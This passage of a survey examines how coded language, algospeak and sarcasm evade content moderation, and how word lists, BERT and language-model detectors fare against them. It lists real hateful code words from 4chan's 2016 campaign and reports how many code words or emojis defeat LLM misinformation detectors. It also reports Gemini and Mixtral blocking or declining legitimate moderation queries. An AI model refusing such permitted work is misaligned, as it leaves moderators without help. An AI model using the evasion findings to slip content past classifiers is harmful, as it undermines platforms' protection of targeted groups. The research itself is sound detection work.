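If someone objects, the speaker can say he intended only the ordinary meaning. This is hard to refute because it is often true. Many people use "cosmopolitan" with no other meaning in mind, so the sentence alone doesn't show what Hawley or anyone else intended. A critic needs evidence from elsewhere, such as the speaker's other remarks, and also has to explain the hidden meaning to people who didn't notice it. Moderators who know the code need such evidence too, because a speaker can use a coded word without intending its second meaning.

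Saul also distinguishes overt dog whistles, which insiders consciously recognize, from covert ones, which work on listeners' prejudices without their noticing. Saul adds that either kind can be unintentional, when someone repeats a phrase without knowing what it conveys. If that phrase carries a hateful message, a moderator will judge the post differently under a rule about what authors intend than under a rule about what readers understand.

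Algospeak has a different purpose. Narendra, the sex educator who writes "seggs", wants every viewer to understand her and only the software to miss the word, so she has no need to deny what she meant. A speaker loses the disguise when the general public learns what a dog whistle means, but a creator who uses algospeak gains viewers when more people understand it. People can still misread algospeak. The actress Julia Fox apologized after commenting unsympathetically on a TikTok post about "mascara", which she had not recognized as a code for sexual abuse. The two categories can also overlap, since the juice box emoji can get past both a filter and most human readers.

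### Operation Google

In September 2016, users of the anonymous message board 4chan invented a code to sabotage a harassment classifier that Jigsaw had presented. The classifier was part of Conversation AI, the research that led to Perspective. According to Mic's *4chan's new racist code*, a list of substitutes for ethnic slurs and group names appeared on the board on September 21. Most were names of technology companies: "Google" stood for Black people, "Skype" for Jews and "Yahoo" for Mexicans. The JC reported that "Skype" sounds like an antisemitic slur, and that "Skittle", for Muslims, referred to a tweet in which Donald Trump Jr. compared Syrian refugees to a bowl of sweets with a few deadly ones in it.

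Couts explained in *Racist trolls are using code words to screw over Google* that the participants at first wanted Jigsaw's system to notice their code and learn that "Google" was a slur, so that the company would end up censoring its own name. Kantrowitz reported in *Racist Social Media Users Have A New Code To Avoid Censorship* that some cited Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, as proof that racists could manipulate AI. Couts predicted that the plan would fail, partly because Google's search engine did not use Conversation AI and partly because the system could tell a racist use of "Skype" from an ordinary one. The second reason probably gave the system too much credit, since five months later Hosseini and colleagues got an insult past Perspective by adding one letter to "idiot".

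Meanwhile, people had begun to use the words in earnest on Twitter. For *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017) collected more than a million tweets containing the words, about a quarter of a million of them unique and in English. They labeled randomly chosen tweets until they had similar numbers of hateful (1,048) and non-hateful (951) ones, so these figures do not show how common the hateful use was.

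A tweet counted as hateful only if it used a code word for a community and seemed to attack that community. A tweet saying that the writer's family always "skypes" them for dinner was harmless under this rule. So was a tweet telling a racist that everybody now knew what "googles" and "skypes" meant and that his account would not last. The second tweet uses the words in their coded sense, so a filter could interpret them correctly and still wrongly flag the tweet.

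The surrounding words often revealed the coded meaning. "Googles" and "skypes" appeared together in 9.6% of the hateful tweets, far more than any other pair. "Gas" almost always appeared in calls to murder Jews. Many users who wrote "skype" also put triple parentheses around names, an older way of marking people as Jewish. But no single word was strong evidence that a tweet was hateful. The highest correlation with the hateful label was 0.149, for #MAGA, Trump's campaign slogan.

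When Magu and colleagues trained a classifier on all the common words together, it missed 175 of the 1,048 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 236 of the 951 others. The classifier could use context that a list of banned words ignores, but some of that context was political. A model that learns to associate #MAGA with hate is likely to make more mistakes on harmless tweets by Trump supporters, much as early versions of Perspective mistook "I am a gay man" for toxic speech.

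### Why codes wear out

A code can stop working because a platform identifies and blocks it, and it can also become offensive in its own right. Linguists call the second process the euphemism treadmill, in which a polite substitute picks up the negative associations of whatever it refers to and speakers have to replace it. "Toilet," for example, was once a polite term. Firoozfar and colleagues connect the treadmill with moderation, since users can drop a code word as soon as it becomes recognizable.

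People do not always replace code words quickly. Magu and colleagues used their classifier to identify users who often posted the 2016 codes, then looked for new terms from those users and found none. They concluded that people adopt new code words slowly. The users may also have had little reason to switch, because no platform could ban "Google" or "Skype" outright, even though newspapers had published the list of codes within weeks and the words no longer concealed much from people.

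Instagram blocked searches for several common hashtags used by communities that promote eating disorders, and members respelled them. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues studied these respellings in *#thyghgapp* (2016), whose title is a respelling of "thigh gap". In 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014, they found that the respellings grew more complex over time. The communities that used them also showed 15–30% more participation and support for disordered eating.

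Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) found that posts under variant spellings of blocked tags discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts in the wider community. This comparison doesn't fully support the title, because people who follow a blocked tag to its new spelling are probably the most committed members and may have posted such things anyway. The study does show that the ban failed to disperse them. The researchers suggested keeping the tags searchable but placing links to help organizations on the results page, or having the search box propose recovery-related terms.

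Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, tracked variant hashtag spellings in more than two million Instagram posts and found that variation became more frequent over time. They also describe distinctive spelling as a way for communities to build solidarity and set themselves apart from outsiders. If so, lifting a ban on the old spelling would not necessarily bring it back, because the new one also signals membership.

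All these variants belong to the first group in the table. Anyone who knows the original tag can read them, and a program that compares spellings could too. They got past a list of exact words, which is much easier to evade than a trained classifier.

### Altered captions and supposed rules

Creators often have less information than Instagram's users, who could at least see which searches failed. *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) examines how Chinese creators handle this in "movie-recap" videos, in which a narrator retells a film with captions on the screen. The study collected 200,913 of these videos from 96 YouTube channels. At least 73 of the channels also operate on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where most have far larger audiences, so the captions probably reflect what creators believe about Douyin's moderation more than YouTube's.

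The narrators generally speak the words normally and alter only the captions. Zhao extracted the captions from the video images and looked only for Chinese characters replaced with Latin letters that indicate their pronunciation. In a video about *The Hobbit*, the captions kept the first character of *jingling*, the word for "elf", but replaced the second with "L". Zhao used GPT-4o to generate candidate pairs of altered and original terms, then checked every entry by hand, producing a dictionary of 2,067 terms. He did not count emojis, words that were skipped, or nicknames such as "Uncle Hat" for the police, so his figures are a lower bound.

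About 80% of the channels altered words at least once, but only 15% of the videos contained an altered term. Across all topics, creators altered the words in the dictionary only about 2.7% of the time. The rate was highest for words about killing, at 5.5%. Words such as "first" and "most" had a rate of only 1.8%, but they are so common that this came to more than 10,000 alterations.

Disguising "first" in a film's plot is odd, but Zhao found a likely reason in two commercial tools that creators use to check their texts for risky words. The most common warning from one of them, Check51, was that a term might violate China's advertising law or had appeared in known penalty cases. The law forbids absolute claims such as "the best". The other tool, Cizhua, also flagged absolute wording, but more often flagged uncivil or violent language. However, the tools' warnings are a poor guide to which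 words creators alter. In a sample of captions, at least one tool flagged 61 of the 171 altered words, and creators had left most of the flagged words unchanged.

Zhao expected creators to be more careful in videos with an embedded advertisement, a sponsored message that the narrator reads out in the middle of the story, since they had more money to lose. The overall result was the opposite. In a comparison that took account of caption length and the creator's following on Douyin, videos with such an advertisement had an alteration rate 1.26 percentage points lower. The pattern varied by topic when he compared them with other videos that the same channels had posted on the same day:

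| Topic of the words | Altered in videos without an embedded ad | Altered in videos with one |
|---|---|---|
| "Most", "first" and similar | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| Blood | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Medical | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Police | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| Poison and drugs | 5.4% | 2.6% |
| Killing | 6.5% | 3.6% |

Zhao interprets this as selective caution, with sponsored creators taking more care over topics that Douyin and the law explicitly warn about and less over the rest. This explanation fits "most" and "first" well, because superlatives in advertisements can break the law. It fits the other topics less well. Creators hardly changed how they treated medical terms, although Douyin warns about those too, and Zhao has no explanation for why they relaxed elsewhere. Only 498 videos had an embedded advertisement, and a separate analysis found no effect after a channel's first one.

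Zhao concludes more broadly that creators respond to the rules they believe in, whatever the platform actually enforces. Douyin has published guidance against algospeak. Its vice president Liang Li said that the word restrictions apply only to e-commerce, and called it a rumor that users must write *mi*, "rice", for "money". Company representatives have also claimed that Douyin can moderate sensitive words even when users alter them. If both claims are true, altering a word is either unnecessary, because the word is allowed, or useless, because Douyin can moderate it anyway. But outsiders cannot check which videos Douyin shows to fewer people, so the evidence that creators are mistaken comes largely from the company they distrust. There is better evidence that creators keep altering words after the company's denials, which Zhao attributes to that distrust.

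The dictionary contains hardly any respellings of political names or terms for LGBTQ people. Zhao suspects that creators avoid these subjects altogether because the possible penalty outweighs the extra views. A collection of codes taken from published posts will therefore tend to miss the subjects people consider most dangerous.

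## How well detectors recover coded meaning

"Did you see Kyle?" is a white supremacist dog whistle because "see Kyle" sounds like the Nazi slogan "Sieg Heil". For *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, Julia Mendelsohn and three colleagues gave GPT-4 a post containing the phrase and asked it to identify the dog whistle. The model correctly said the post signaled white supremacy, but it attributed this to a hand sign and didn't mention that the phrase sounds like "Sieg Heil".

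A system handling such a post has to detect that an expression is coded, decode it, and judge whether the post is harmful. GPT-4 classified this post correctly without decoding the phrase. Conversely, a system may decode "unalive" as "kill" or "suicide" and still be unable to tell a threat from a request for help. Published detection scores usually measure only one of these tasks, and a good score on one is weak evidence of ability at the others.

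### Word lists and the dog whistle glossary

The simplest detector flags every post that contains a word from a banned list. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, note that such lists make mistakes even when they contain only swear words. In the 1990s, for example, AOL censored the name of a British town. The method works even less well for coded words, because a list that includes "pot" would also flag posts about cooking, and someone has to know a code word before they can add it.

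Mendelsohn and her colleagues compiled the best-known list of dog whistles, a glossary with 340 entries and more than 1,000 variants, mostly from the United States. Each entry gives the covert meaning, the group that uses the expression, a source and a real example. The team relied on academic work, press reports, blogs and community wikis, because they were outsiders to nearly all of these groups and insiders have little reason to explain their codes. They warn against using the glossary as a ban list, because it includes terms such as "bankers" and "the Federal Reserve", which people mostly use to talk about banking.

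The team used the glossary to test how Perspective, a toxicity classifier, handles dog whistles. They took 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech detectors, and filled the blank in each with an ordinary group name, a slur or a dog whistle. Perspective then scored the resulting 7,665 sentences. On average, the sentences with dog whistles got the lowest toxicity scores, whether the terms were racist, antisemitic or transphobic. More surprisingly, sentences with ordinary group names scored higher than those with slurs. The team suggests that Perspective may not recognize some slurs as references to a group. If so, the classifier was reacting to the names of frequently attacked groups, as it did with "I am a gay man".

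This test changed only the name of the target and kept the rest of the sentence openly hostile. Politicians usually put a dog whistle in a respectable sentence, as Hawley did with "cosmopolitan agenda", so real examples probably score even lower. But some of the filled-in templates may be sentences nobody would write.

Zhu and colleagues similarly replaced formal terms with slang in 1,000 sentences each about sex, drugs and weapons. Perspective's average score fell from 0.61 to 0.52 for sex and from 0.21 to 0.18 for drugs, and hardly changed for weapons. The drug scores were low from the start because Perspective measures rudeness, and an offer to sell drugs can be polite. A site that wants to stop drug sales would need a different classifier even if nobody used slang.

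### Similar words and masked words

Moderators can use word2vec to look for coded terms that they haven't yet listed. The program gives each word in a large collection of posts a position based on the words around it. Moderators can then search for the words closest to a few known terms. If a code is common in the posts, it can end up close to the word it replaces.

This method's weakness is that it gives each word only one position. If most people on a forum use "ice" for frozen water, those sentences determine the word's position, and its use for methamphetamine is lost. Zhu and colleagues tested the method on 1.27 million Reddit posts about drugs and online drug markets, checking the results against a list of drug slang from the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Only nine of the 100 words that word2vec ranked highest were on the list.

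Their own method uses BERT, the model that fills in blanks, and looks at sentences one at a time:

1. The program collects every sentence that contains a formal drug name, such as "heroin", and blanks out the name.
2. BERT, after further training on the forum's posts, proposes words for each blank. The program keeps a sentence only if a drug name is among the first five proposals. It discards "Why is it so hard to find ___?", because "jobs" would fit just as well.
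3. For each word *c* in BERT's vocabulary, the program adds up the probabilities *h* that BERT gives it in the remaining sentences *m*, so that its weight is *w*(*c*) = Σ *h*(*c*, *m*). The words with the highest weights are the suspected euphemisms.

The method ranked 36 terms from the DEA's list in its top 100, or 26 without the filter in step 2. The true figure is probably higher, because when Zhu and colleagues examined ten of the highest-ranked "errors", five were real drug slang missing from the list. For weapons and sex, the method found only about 20 listed terms in the top 100.

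Identifying the drug a euphemism referred to was harder than detecting the euphemism. A second program had to match each detected euphemism to one of 33 drug names. Its first choice was right 20% of the time, compared with 3% for random guessing, and the right name was among its first three choices 38% of the time. A moderator using both programs would often learn that "ice" refers to a drug but not which one.

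BERT can propose only single items from a fixed vocabulary, so the method cannot find phrases or most new coinages. The method also did poorly in a preliminary test on hate speech, producing many false matches. Zhu and colleagues think this is because "pot" always refers to the same drug, while the people in their data used racial slurs loosely and interchangeably with ordinary swear words. The context around a slur is therefore a weaker clue to which word belongs there.

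### Searching for unlisted dog whistles

Mendelsohn and her colleagues asked GPT-3 for examples of dog whistles, and it produced 153 of the 340 in their glossary. It produced 69% of those from formal politics but only 13% of those from the internet, and the only symbol it produced was the triple parentheses. It was probably best at producing dog whistles that journalists and scholars had already written about.

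*Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) sets up a more systematic test, in which a system receives a collection of posts and a fifth of the known dog whistles in it, and has to find the rest. The three collections are 16,000 Reddit posts that each contain a dog whistle, about 300,000 posts from Gab (a network popular with the far right), and seven million tweets, most of them harmless.

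The team also built its own system, EarShot. For each post containing a known dog whistle, it uses a sentence encoder to find the post closest in meaning. In one version, a language model lists any dog whistles in these neighboring posts. The other version uses a hate speech classifier or a language model to discard posts that seem harmless, then extracts keywords from the rest. The table shows the best variant of each method. Precision is the share of suggested terms that were in the answer key, and recall is the share of hidden terms the method found.

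| Method | Reddit: precision / recall | Gab: precision / recall | Twitter: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 5.5% / 8.4% | 1.6% / 4.1% | 3.0% / 1.5% |
| Masked-word prediction | 1.9% / 3.4% | 0.2% / 9.5% | 0.6% / 0.7% |
| EarShot, language model lists terms | 20.3% / 56.3% | 3.0% / 13.6% | 0.9% / 60.3% |
| EarShot, filter and keywords | 14.9% / 13.5% | 14.8% / 1.7% | 10.0% / 1.5% |

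On Twitter, the version with the language model found more than 80 hidden terms, but a moderator would have had to review over 100 suggestions for each one found. One in ten of the filtered version's suggestions was correct, but it found only two terms. Its best results on Twitter and Gab came from using a hate speech classifier as the filter, which is an awkward choice for finding expressions that such classifiers miss. On Gab it returned mainly explicit slurs.

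No method found emoji codes, such as the glass of milk, or ambiguous phrases, such as "Federal Reserve". The methods also had trouble with recent terms such as "jogger", which became a racist code in 2020. This last failure is the most serious because the search is meant to find new codes.

The precision figures are probably too low, because real dog whistles missing from the answer key counted as errors. The recall figures may be too high, because the language models' training data could have included the glossary. EarShot used small open models from 2023 and 2024, and a stronger model might perform better on the same posts.

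### Decoding a known code

Coded terms are easier to decode when someone has already identified them, but GPT-3 still needed a lot of help in 2023. When Mendelsohn and her colleagues had it complete sentences such as "'cosmopolitan' means", it gave the covert meaning only 8.5% of the time. The figure rose to 54.3% when they added a definition of dog whistles and changed "means" to "secretly means".

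In *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak*, Fillies and Paschke (2024) gave GPT-4 a list of 69 algospeak terms that other researchers had collected and checked with TikTok creators. GPT-4 decoded 79.4% of them without context, including all 17 respellings but only 13 of 21 emojis. Given an example sentence for each of the 14 terms it had missed, it decoded 13 of them, which raised the total to 98.5%.

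The test conditions favored GPT-4. In each prompt, Fillies and Paschke told it that the term was a disguise and what kind it was, for example that it sounded like the intended phrase. They had also refined the prompts until the prompts worked for more than half of the terms in each category. GPT-4 may already have known many of the terms, because the press had written about them by then. The result is good evidence that a language model can decode established algospeak, but GPT-4 did not have to find any of the terms in a post.

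### Telling coded from innocent uses

In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) scored noticing a dog whistle separately from decoding it. They gave language models and 62 paid crowd workers 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle. Some of the others used the same words innocently. The models had to name the dog whistle and define it themselves, while the crowd workers could choose from seven options. The table gives the accuracy for each question when the models' prompts included a few examples.

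| Question | Crowd workers | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog whistle? | 66.8% | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| Which expression is it? | 49.0% | 71.1% | 75.5% |
| What does it mean? | 47.3% | 67.0% | 73.5% |

The models often detected that something was wrong with a sentence but then picked an expression that was provocative, not coded. The crowd workers did worse on every question. Always answering "no" would presumably score 50% in each row, and the workers did no better than that on the last two questions. Their low scores are less surprising given that a dog whistle is meant to escape most readers. A model can therefore outperform the average person on this task and still be far from reliable.

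Kruk and colleagues got better results from a narrower question. They gave GPT-4 a dog whistle, its coded meaning and ten sentences containing the word, and asked which sentences used it as code. They repeated the question and kept only the answers that stayed the same. In a small hand-labeled set, with three repetitions, 95.7% of the sentences GPT-4 labeled as coded were correctly labeled.

They then applied this method to about 100,000 passages from Reddit and the US Congress that contained a term from the glossary. This produced Silent Signals, a dataset of 16,550 coded examples of 298 dog whistles. In a hand check of 400 examples, 85.3% were correct. In another 4%, the word was coded but had a meaning that the glossary did not list. For instance, the glossary lists "terrorist" as an anti-Muslim dog whistle, but some Reddit users used it to mean liberals.

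Most of the remaining errors came from people who used the coded sense without endorsing it. In 2001, Representative Cynthia McKinney warned of Muslims' fears that the US campaign against terrorism would become a war against Islam. GPT-4 identified the association between "terrorist" and Muslims, but McKinney was criticizing that association. The tweet telling a racist that everybody knew what "skypes" meant is a similar case.

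The method also misses an unknown number of coded passages, because Kruk and colleagues discarded any on which GPT-4 gave inconsistent answers. In two of the other models, safety measures interfered with moderation work. Gemini's safety system blocked some answers about sentences with words such as "groomers", and Mixtral declined to answer some of the questions.

### Finding codes in recent posts

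In the most recent test, Firoozfar and colleagues used their 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts to measure how well three newer language models detect coded expressions. Each model had to decide whether a post contained a coded expression and mark the exact words. Every prompt had the same four examples, and some also described the 11 classes of coded expression.

| Model | Classes in prompt | Coded posts caught | Flagged posts that were coded | Coded expressions found | Marked expressions that were coded |
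|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | No | 60.3% | 87.9% | 48.3% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 77.2% | 86.3% | 62.3% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 71.9% | 86.1% | 61.8% | 74.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 80.2% | 81.9% | 66.0% | 72.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | No | 66.9% | 84.8% | 53.4% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | Yes | 73.4% | 86.0% | 58.9% | 71.3% |

The descriptions of coded language helped all three models catch more coded posts. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 also raised more false alarms, while DeepSeek V4 became slightly more precise. But Firoozfar and colleagues also tried four older classifications, and two of them made GPT-5.4 less accurate than it was with none.

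The descriptions helped more with some kinds of code than others. With them, GPT-5.4 caught 95% of the posts that used a cipher or similar rule, up from 59%. It caught 71% of the posts that used ordinary words, such as "accountant", in a new agreed sense, up from 56%. The second gain was smaller because a prompt can't supply a convention that the model has never encountered, though it can explain how to read a word backwards.

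Firoozfar and colleagues repeated the test on 800 Chinese reviews from Google Maps, about half of them coded, without adapting the descriptions. With the descriptions, accuracy rose from 58% to 70% for GPT-5.4, from 72% to 81% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 55% to 63% for DeepSeek V4. Without them, GPT-5.4 found only 12% of the coded expressions in these reviews, so success with English slang doesn't reliably predict success in other languages.

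For comparison, the team trained two conventional classifiers on labeled English posts and tested them only on posts with keywords that were absent from their training data. A platform faces roughly this situation when its users have just switched to a new word. The classifiers were right about 68% of the time, while always answering "not coded" would have been right 55% of the time. Classifying posts by their word2vec similarity to known terms was right 51.5% of the time. The language models were not restricted in the same way, and their training data may have included many of the codes. Some of their advantage may therefore come from previous exposure to particular words, which would not help with the next code.

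The test also makes the task look easier than it would be on a platform. Almost 45% of the posts in this deliberately selected sample contained coded language. With the descriptions, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 10% of the uncoded posts. If its error rates were the same on a site where one post in a hundred is coded, about 93 of every 100 posts it flagged would be false alarms. The share of false alarms might be lower in practice, since many of the uncoded posts in the sample contained suspicious words that ordinary posts lack.

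### How much disguise defeats a detector

Disguising more words in a message makes it harder for a detector to recognize, but also harder for readers to understand. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) tried to measure both effects in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*. They define a point of "majority understandable modulation", beyond which most of the audience can no longer understand the message. This point depends on what the writer and readers already share.

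Researchers wrote 20 short sentences with false claims about COVID-19, for example that wearing a mask deprives the brain of oxygen and kills the wearer. GPT-4o identified the words in each sentence that most revealed it as misinformation. A researcher then altered these words using seven strategies, each at five increasing levels, which produced 700 altered sentences. In one version of the mask sentence, emojis gradually replace "brain", "die", "oxygen", "mask" and "wear".

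Seven language models then played two roles. As detectors, they had to say whether a sentence contained misinformation. As readers, they had to reconstruct the original words. For each strategy, Fillies and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of sentences detected at level *d*:

D(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*d* − *x*₀)))

Here *k* is the steepness of the fall and *x*₀ is the level at which the detector misses half the sentences. The readers' results follow a similar curve. The table gives both halfway points for GPT-4o-mini, in altered words per sentence.

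| Strategy | Detector misses half | Reader fails on half |
|---|---|---|
| Code words | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Emojis | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Respelling as another real word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Abbreviations | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Paraphrases | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Sound-alike spellings | 5.2, beyond the tested range | not reached |
| Respelling as a non-word | not reached | not reached |

Half the statements got past the detector with 2.7 code words, compared with 4.4 paraphrases. Replacing letters with digits or symbols hardly worked, and GPT-4o-mini still flagged more than 80% of these sentences at the highest level. Simple respellings defeated Perspective in 2017, so detectors have improved on this point.

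The exact figures are uncertain. An appendix to the same paper gives 3.7 code words for GPT-4o-mini instead of 2.7, and each curve is based on only six points. The order of the two strategies is more reliable, because code words defeated all seven detectors sooner than paraphrases did. It took the fewest code words, about 1.7, to defeat the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1.

But code words made sentences hard to reconstruct even sooner. With a single code word in the sentence, GPT-4o-mini recovered the original only 40% of the time. As a detector, it still flagged most such sentences, so it could evidently judge a statement false without decoding every word. This result does not show that code words are an effective disguise, because a message is useless to the writer if its audience can't read it. Code words work when a group has already learned them, and the experiment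 had no such group.

The reader's scores for paraphrases are also hard to interpret, because a reconstruction counted as correct only if it was at least 95% similar to the original wording. A person can understand "face covering" without guessing that the original said "mask". The detector's failures are ambiguous too, because it was instructed to judge only the statement it was given, and a sentence may no longer make a false claim when read literally once code words have replaced the important words.

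Fillies and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept. All the sentences were in English and about COVID-19, and a researcher invented the disguises instead of collecting them from posts. The study tested models from 2024 and 2025 but no human readers. The halfway points of the fitted curves may be quite different for hate speech, or for readers who have used a code for months.

### From a decoded post to a judgment of harm

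Few of these tests measure whether the coded message does any harm. The drug forums that Zhu and colleagues searched, for example, include people comparing experiences as well as people selling drugs. Firoozfar and colleagues suggest using a code detector only as a first step, after which another model or a person would assess the writer's intent, the target and the context, but they have not tested such a system.

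In *Beyond Algorithmic Detection*, Agarwal and Falade (2026) started with more than 700,000 Reddit discussions about climate and selected 13,780 posts likely to evade moderation. They had a language model assess how harmful the posts were, and its assessments agreed substantially with the consensus of experts (kappa = 0.73, on a scale like that of Krippendorff's alpha).

They also found that the harm depended on the audience. Readers in general could recognize a euphemistic label, but recognizing misused scientific jargon took expertise, and where experts did so, the harm was 16.5% lower. This suggests that the same post can be more harmful in a general forum than among specialists, even when a detector has decoded it correctly in both. The finding comes from one topic on one platform, and agreement with experts about climate posts doesn't guarantee agreement about racist codes. A platform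 would also have to decide separately whether a harmful post breaks its rules, and some companies now use language models to do this.

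## Why sarcasm and irony mislead classifiers in both directions

A glossary can record what a coded word means, but it can't do the same for an ironic sentence, whose meaning depends on context. Suppose someone writes "The refugees have been busy again" on a town's Facebook page. Under a photo of a flower bed that refugees planted, this is praise. Under a report of a burglary with no known suspect, it is abuse, because it accuses refugees of the crime. In reply to a man who blames refugees for everything and is now complaining that a storm knocked down his fence, it is counter-speech (speech that opposes hateful speech), because it mocks him for blaming them.

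A classifier that receives only the sentence will either miss the abuse or flag the praise and the joke at the bigot's expense along with it. More training on isolated sentences can't solve this, because the information that separates the three cases is elsewhere on the page.

### Reversed meanings and echoed views

The philosopher Paul Grice explained irony as meaning something other than what the words say. On his account, a listener realizes that the speaker can't believe what she literally said, assumes that she still wants to communicate something, and looks for an obviously related claim, usually the opposite. This account works well for "Another triumph from our resident expert", posted after the expert has deleted the team's files. But Popa-Wyatt (2014) points out that such accounts leave out the speaker's attitude, such as mockery or scorn.

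Sperber and Wilson (1998), in *Irony and relevance*, reject the idea that irony means the opposite of what is said. In one of their examples, a mother looks at her child's messy room and says, "I love children who keep their rooms clean." The remark is ironic, but she means it literally, so the opposite can't be her message. In their view, an ironic speaker echoes a thought and distances herself from it. The thought may be something another person has just said, a view she attributes to someone, or a general hope or norm. For example, "It's lovely weather", said in a downpour, echoes what everyone had hoped for.

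The refugee example shows why the difference matters for moderation. The two ironic comments use the same words, but one attacks refugees and the other defends them. The writer under the burglary report echoes approving talk about hard-working refugees, while the writer under the fence complaint echoes the complainer. A program that detected the irony and reversed the friendly tone would read both comments as attacks on refugees, and it would be wrong about the second. To classify both correctly, it would have to work out whose view each writer is echoing.

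Sperber and Wilson also use the echo to explain why people use irony to blame by apparent praise much more often than to praise by apparent blame. Norms are always available to echo, so anyone can say "How punctual!" to a latecomer. Apparent blame has to echo a particular person's view. If a tennis player reaches the semi-final, "John was certainly knocked out early" is ironic only if somebody had expected or wanted him to lose. This asymmetry fits the two errors that classifiers make. Hostile ironic comments can use the friendly words of a norm, which get low toxicity scores. Ironic comments in defense of a group often have to repeat a bigot's words, which get high scores, and only readers who know whose words they are will understand the irony.

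Two linguists to whom Sperber and Wilson were replying thought that the echo theory left the source of the echo too vague in many examples, and a theory that counts universal wishes as sources is hard to refute. In a rival account, which Wilson explains in *The pragmatics of verbal irony* (2006), the speaker pretends to make a statement and expects the audience to see through the pretence. The two accounts have much the same consequence for a moderator, because in both the reader needs to recognize an attitude that the words don't state.

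Attitudes also come in degrees. Sperber and Wilson mention Mark Antony, who repeats that Brutus is an honourable man, a little more ironically each time. An annotator who could only choose "ironic" or "not ironic" would have to decide where the irony starts.

### What writers mean and what readers notice

To find out how often readers miss sarcasm, Oprea and Magdy (*iSarcasm*, 2019) asked Twitter users to submit one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own. The users had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rephrase it without sarcasm, and a linguist discarded tweets whose explanations made no sense. This left 777 sarcastic and 3,707 non-sarcastic tweets. "Sarcastic" here covers irony in general, including satire and overstatement.

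For part of the collection, three other people labeled each tweet, and the majority decided the label. Oprea and Magdy chose annotators who shared a gender and country, to reduce cultural differences between them.

| | Readers saw sarcasm | Readers saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Author meant sarcasm | 61 | 26 |
| Author meant none | 50 | 322 |

Readers missed 30% of the intended sarcasm, and 45% of the tweets they thought were sarcastic were sincere. The second figure is high partly because there were four times as many sincere tweets as sarcastic ones. The readers also often disagreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.36 to 0.39 for each pair.

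Some of the misses were probably unavoidable. In one tweet from the collection, the writer thanks an author for being so entertaining at a book signing. According to the explanation, that author had accused the writer of lying about having a flight to catch, which nobody could tell from the tweet alone.

Seven sarcasm detectors did much worse than the readers. The best had an F1 of 0.364, compared with 0.616 for people and 0.874 for the same detector on an older dataset. Calling every tweet sarcastic would score about 0.32, so the detectors had learned almost nothing useful for this material. The older dataset consisted of tweets that their writers had tagged with hashtags such as #sarcasm, while no tweet in iSarcasm had such a tag. People who add a tag may do so because the sarcasm would otherwise be hard to notice, or they may favor a particular style. In either case, detectors trained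 on those tweets learn a special kind of sarcasm. These detectors predate today's language models, but the labeling problem doesn't depend on the model.

Third-party labels record how a post looked to people other than its author, which may be what a moderator wants. Oprea and Magdy recommend considering how different audiences might interpret a post when the task is to detect hate speech, and what the author meant when the task is to measure opinions. But if raters take a sarcastic insult at face value, they label it harmless, and a classifier trained on those labels learns that such wording is safe. A majority vote corrects one rater's slip but not ignorance that all the raters share. Developers then use the same kind of labels to score the finished model, so if it flags the insult, that counts as a false positive.

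### Hostile wording as a cue for sarcasm

Sarcasm in the narrower sense is aggressive irony aimed at a victim. In *The unbearable hurtfulness of sarcasm*, Frenda, Cignarella and colleagues (2022) examined it in 4,849 Italian tweets labeled for irony and sarcasm. Of these, 1,740 came from a collection about immigrants, Muslims and Roma that was also labeled for hate speech. In one tweet from that collection, the writer proposed bringing some warmth to a Roma camp for Christmas, and offered to supply the petrol while readers supplied the matches. Annotators labeled it aggressive and hateful but not offensive, since it suggests arson without using any insulting words.

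The team measured association with Yule's Q, which runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no association. Sarcasm had a Q of 0.59 with aggressiveness and 0.37 with hate speech. Other kinds of irony were significantly associated with offensiveness (0.32) and stereotypes (0.26), but not with aggressiveness or hate speech.

Frenda and colleagues then looked at the mistakes shared by the three best systems in a 2018 competition. All three missed the same 59% of the sarcastic tweets on general subjects such as school reform, but only 15% of those from the hate speech collection. Among sincere tweets in that collection, all three wrongly detected irony in 7 of the 24 aggressive ones and 16 of the 96 non-aggressive ones. The systems seem to have treated hostility as a sign of sarcasm.

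There are too few false alarms to prove much, and topic may explain part of the gap in misses. In the training data, 33% of the tweets from the hate speech collection were sarcastic, compared with 17% of the rest, so a system could do well by associating immigration with sarcasm. A system that relied on either topic or hostile wording would fail on friendly wording about a neutral subject. Adding a sarcasm detector to a toxicity classifier would therefore help less than one might hope, because the sarcasm that both can recognize already sounds hostile.

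### Language models that flag harmless sarcasm

In *SarcasTraps*, Metin and Keküllüoğlu (2026) tested hate speech detection separately on sarcastic and literal texts. They collected 479 entries from Ekşi Sözlük, a Turkish site where users write short comments under a title. They chose titles that were likely to attract hostility and concerned Greeks, Jews or Israelis, and refugees. Three native speakers labeled every entry for both hate speech and sarcasm. For sarcastic entries, they worked out the intended message and then judged whether it was hateful.

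One hateful entry appears under a title about an "invasion" of an Istanbul beach by Syrians. The writer calls the Syrians brothers and asks if they shouldn't enjoy the beach a little when they are so tired from the war. Out of context, the entry could be a plea for kindness. In a harmless entry, the writer answers the question of whether Freemasons or Jews rule the world by saying that minibus and taxi drivers do.

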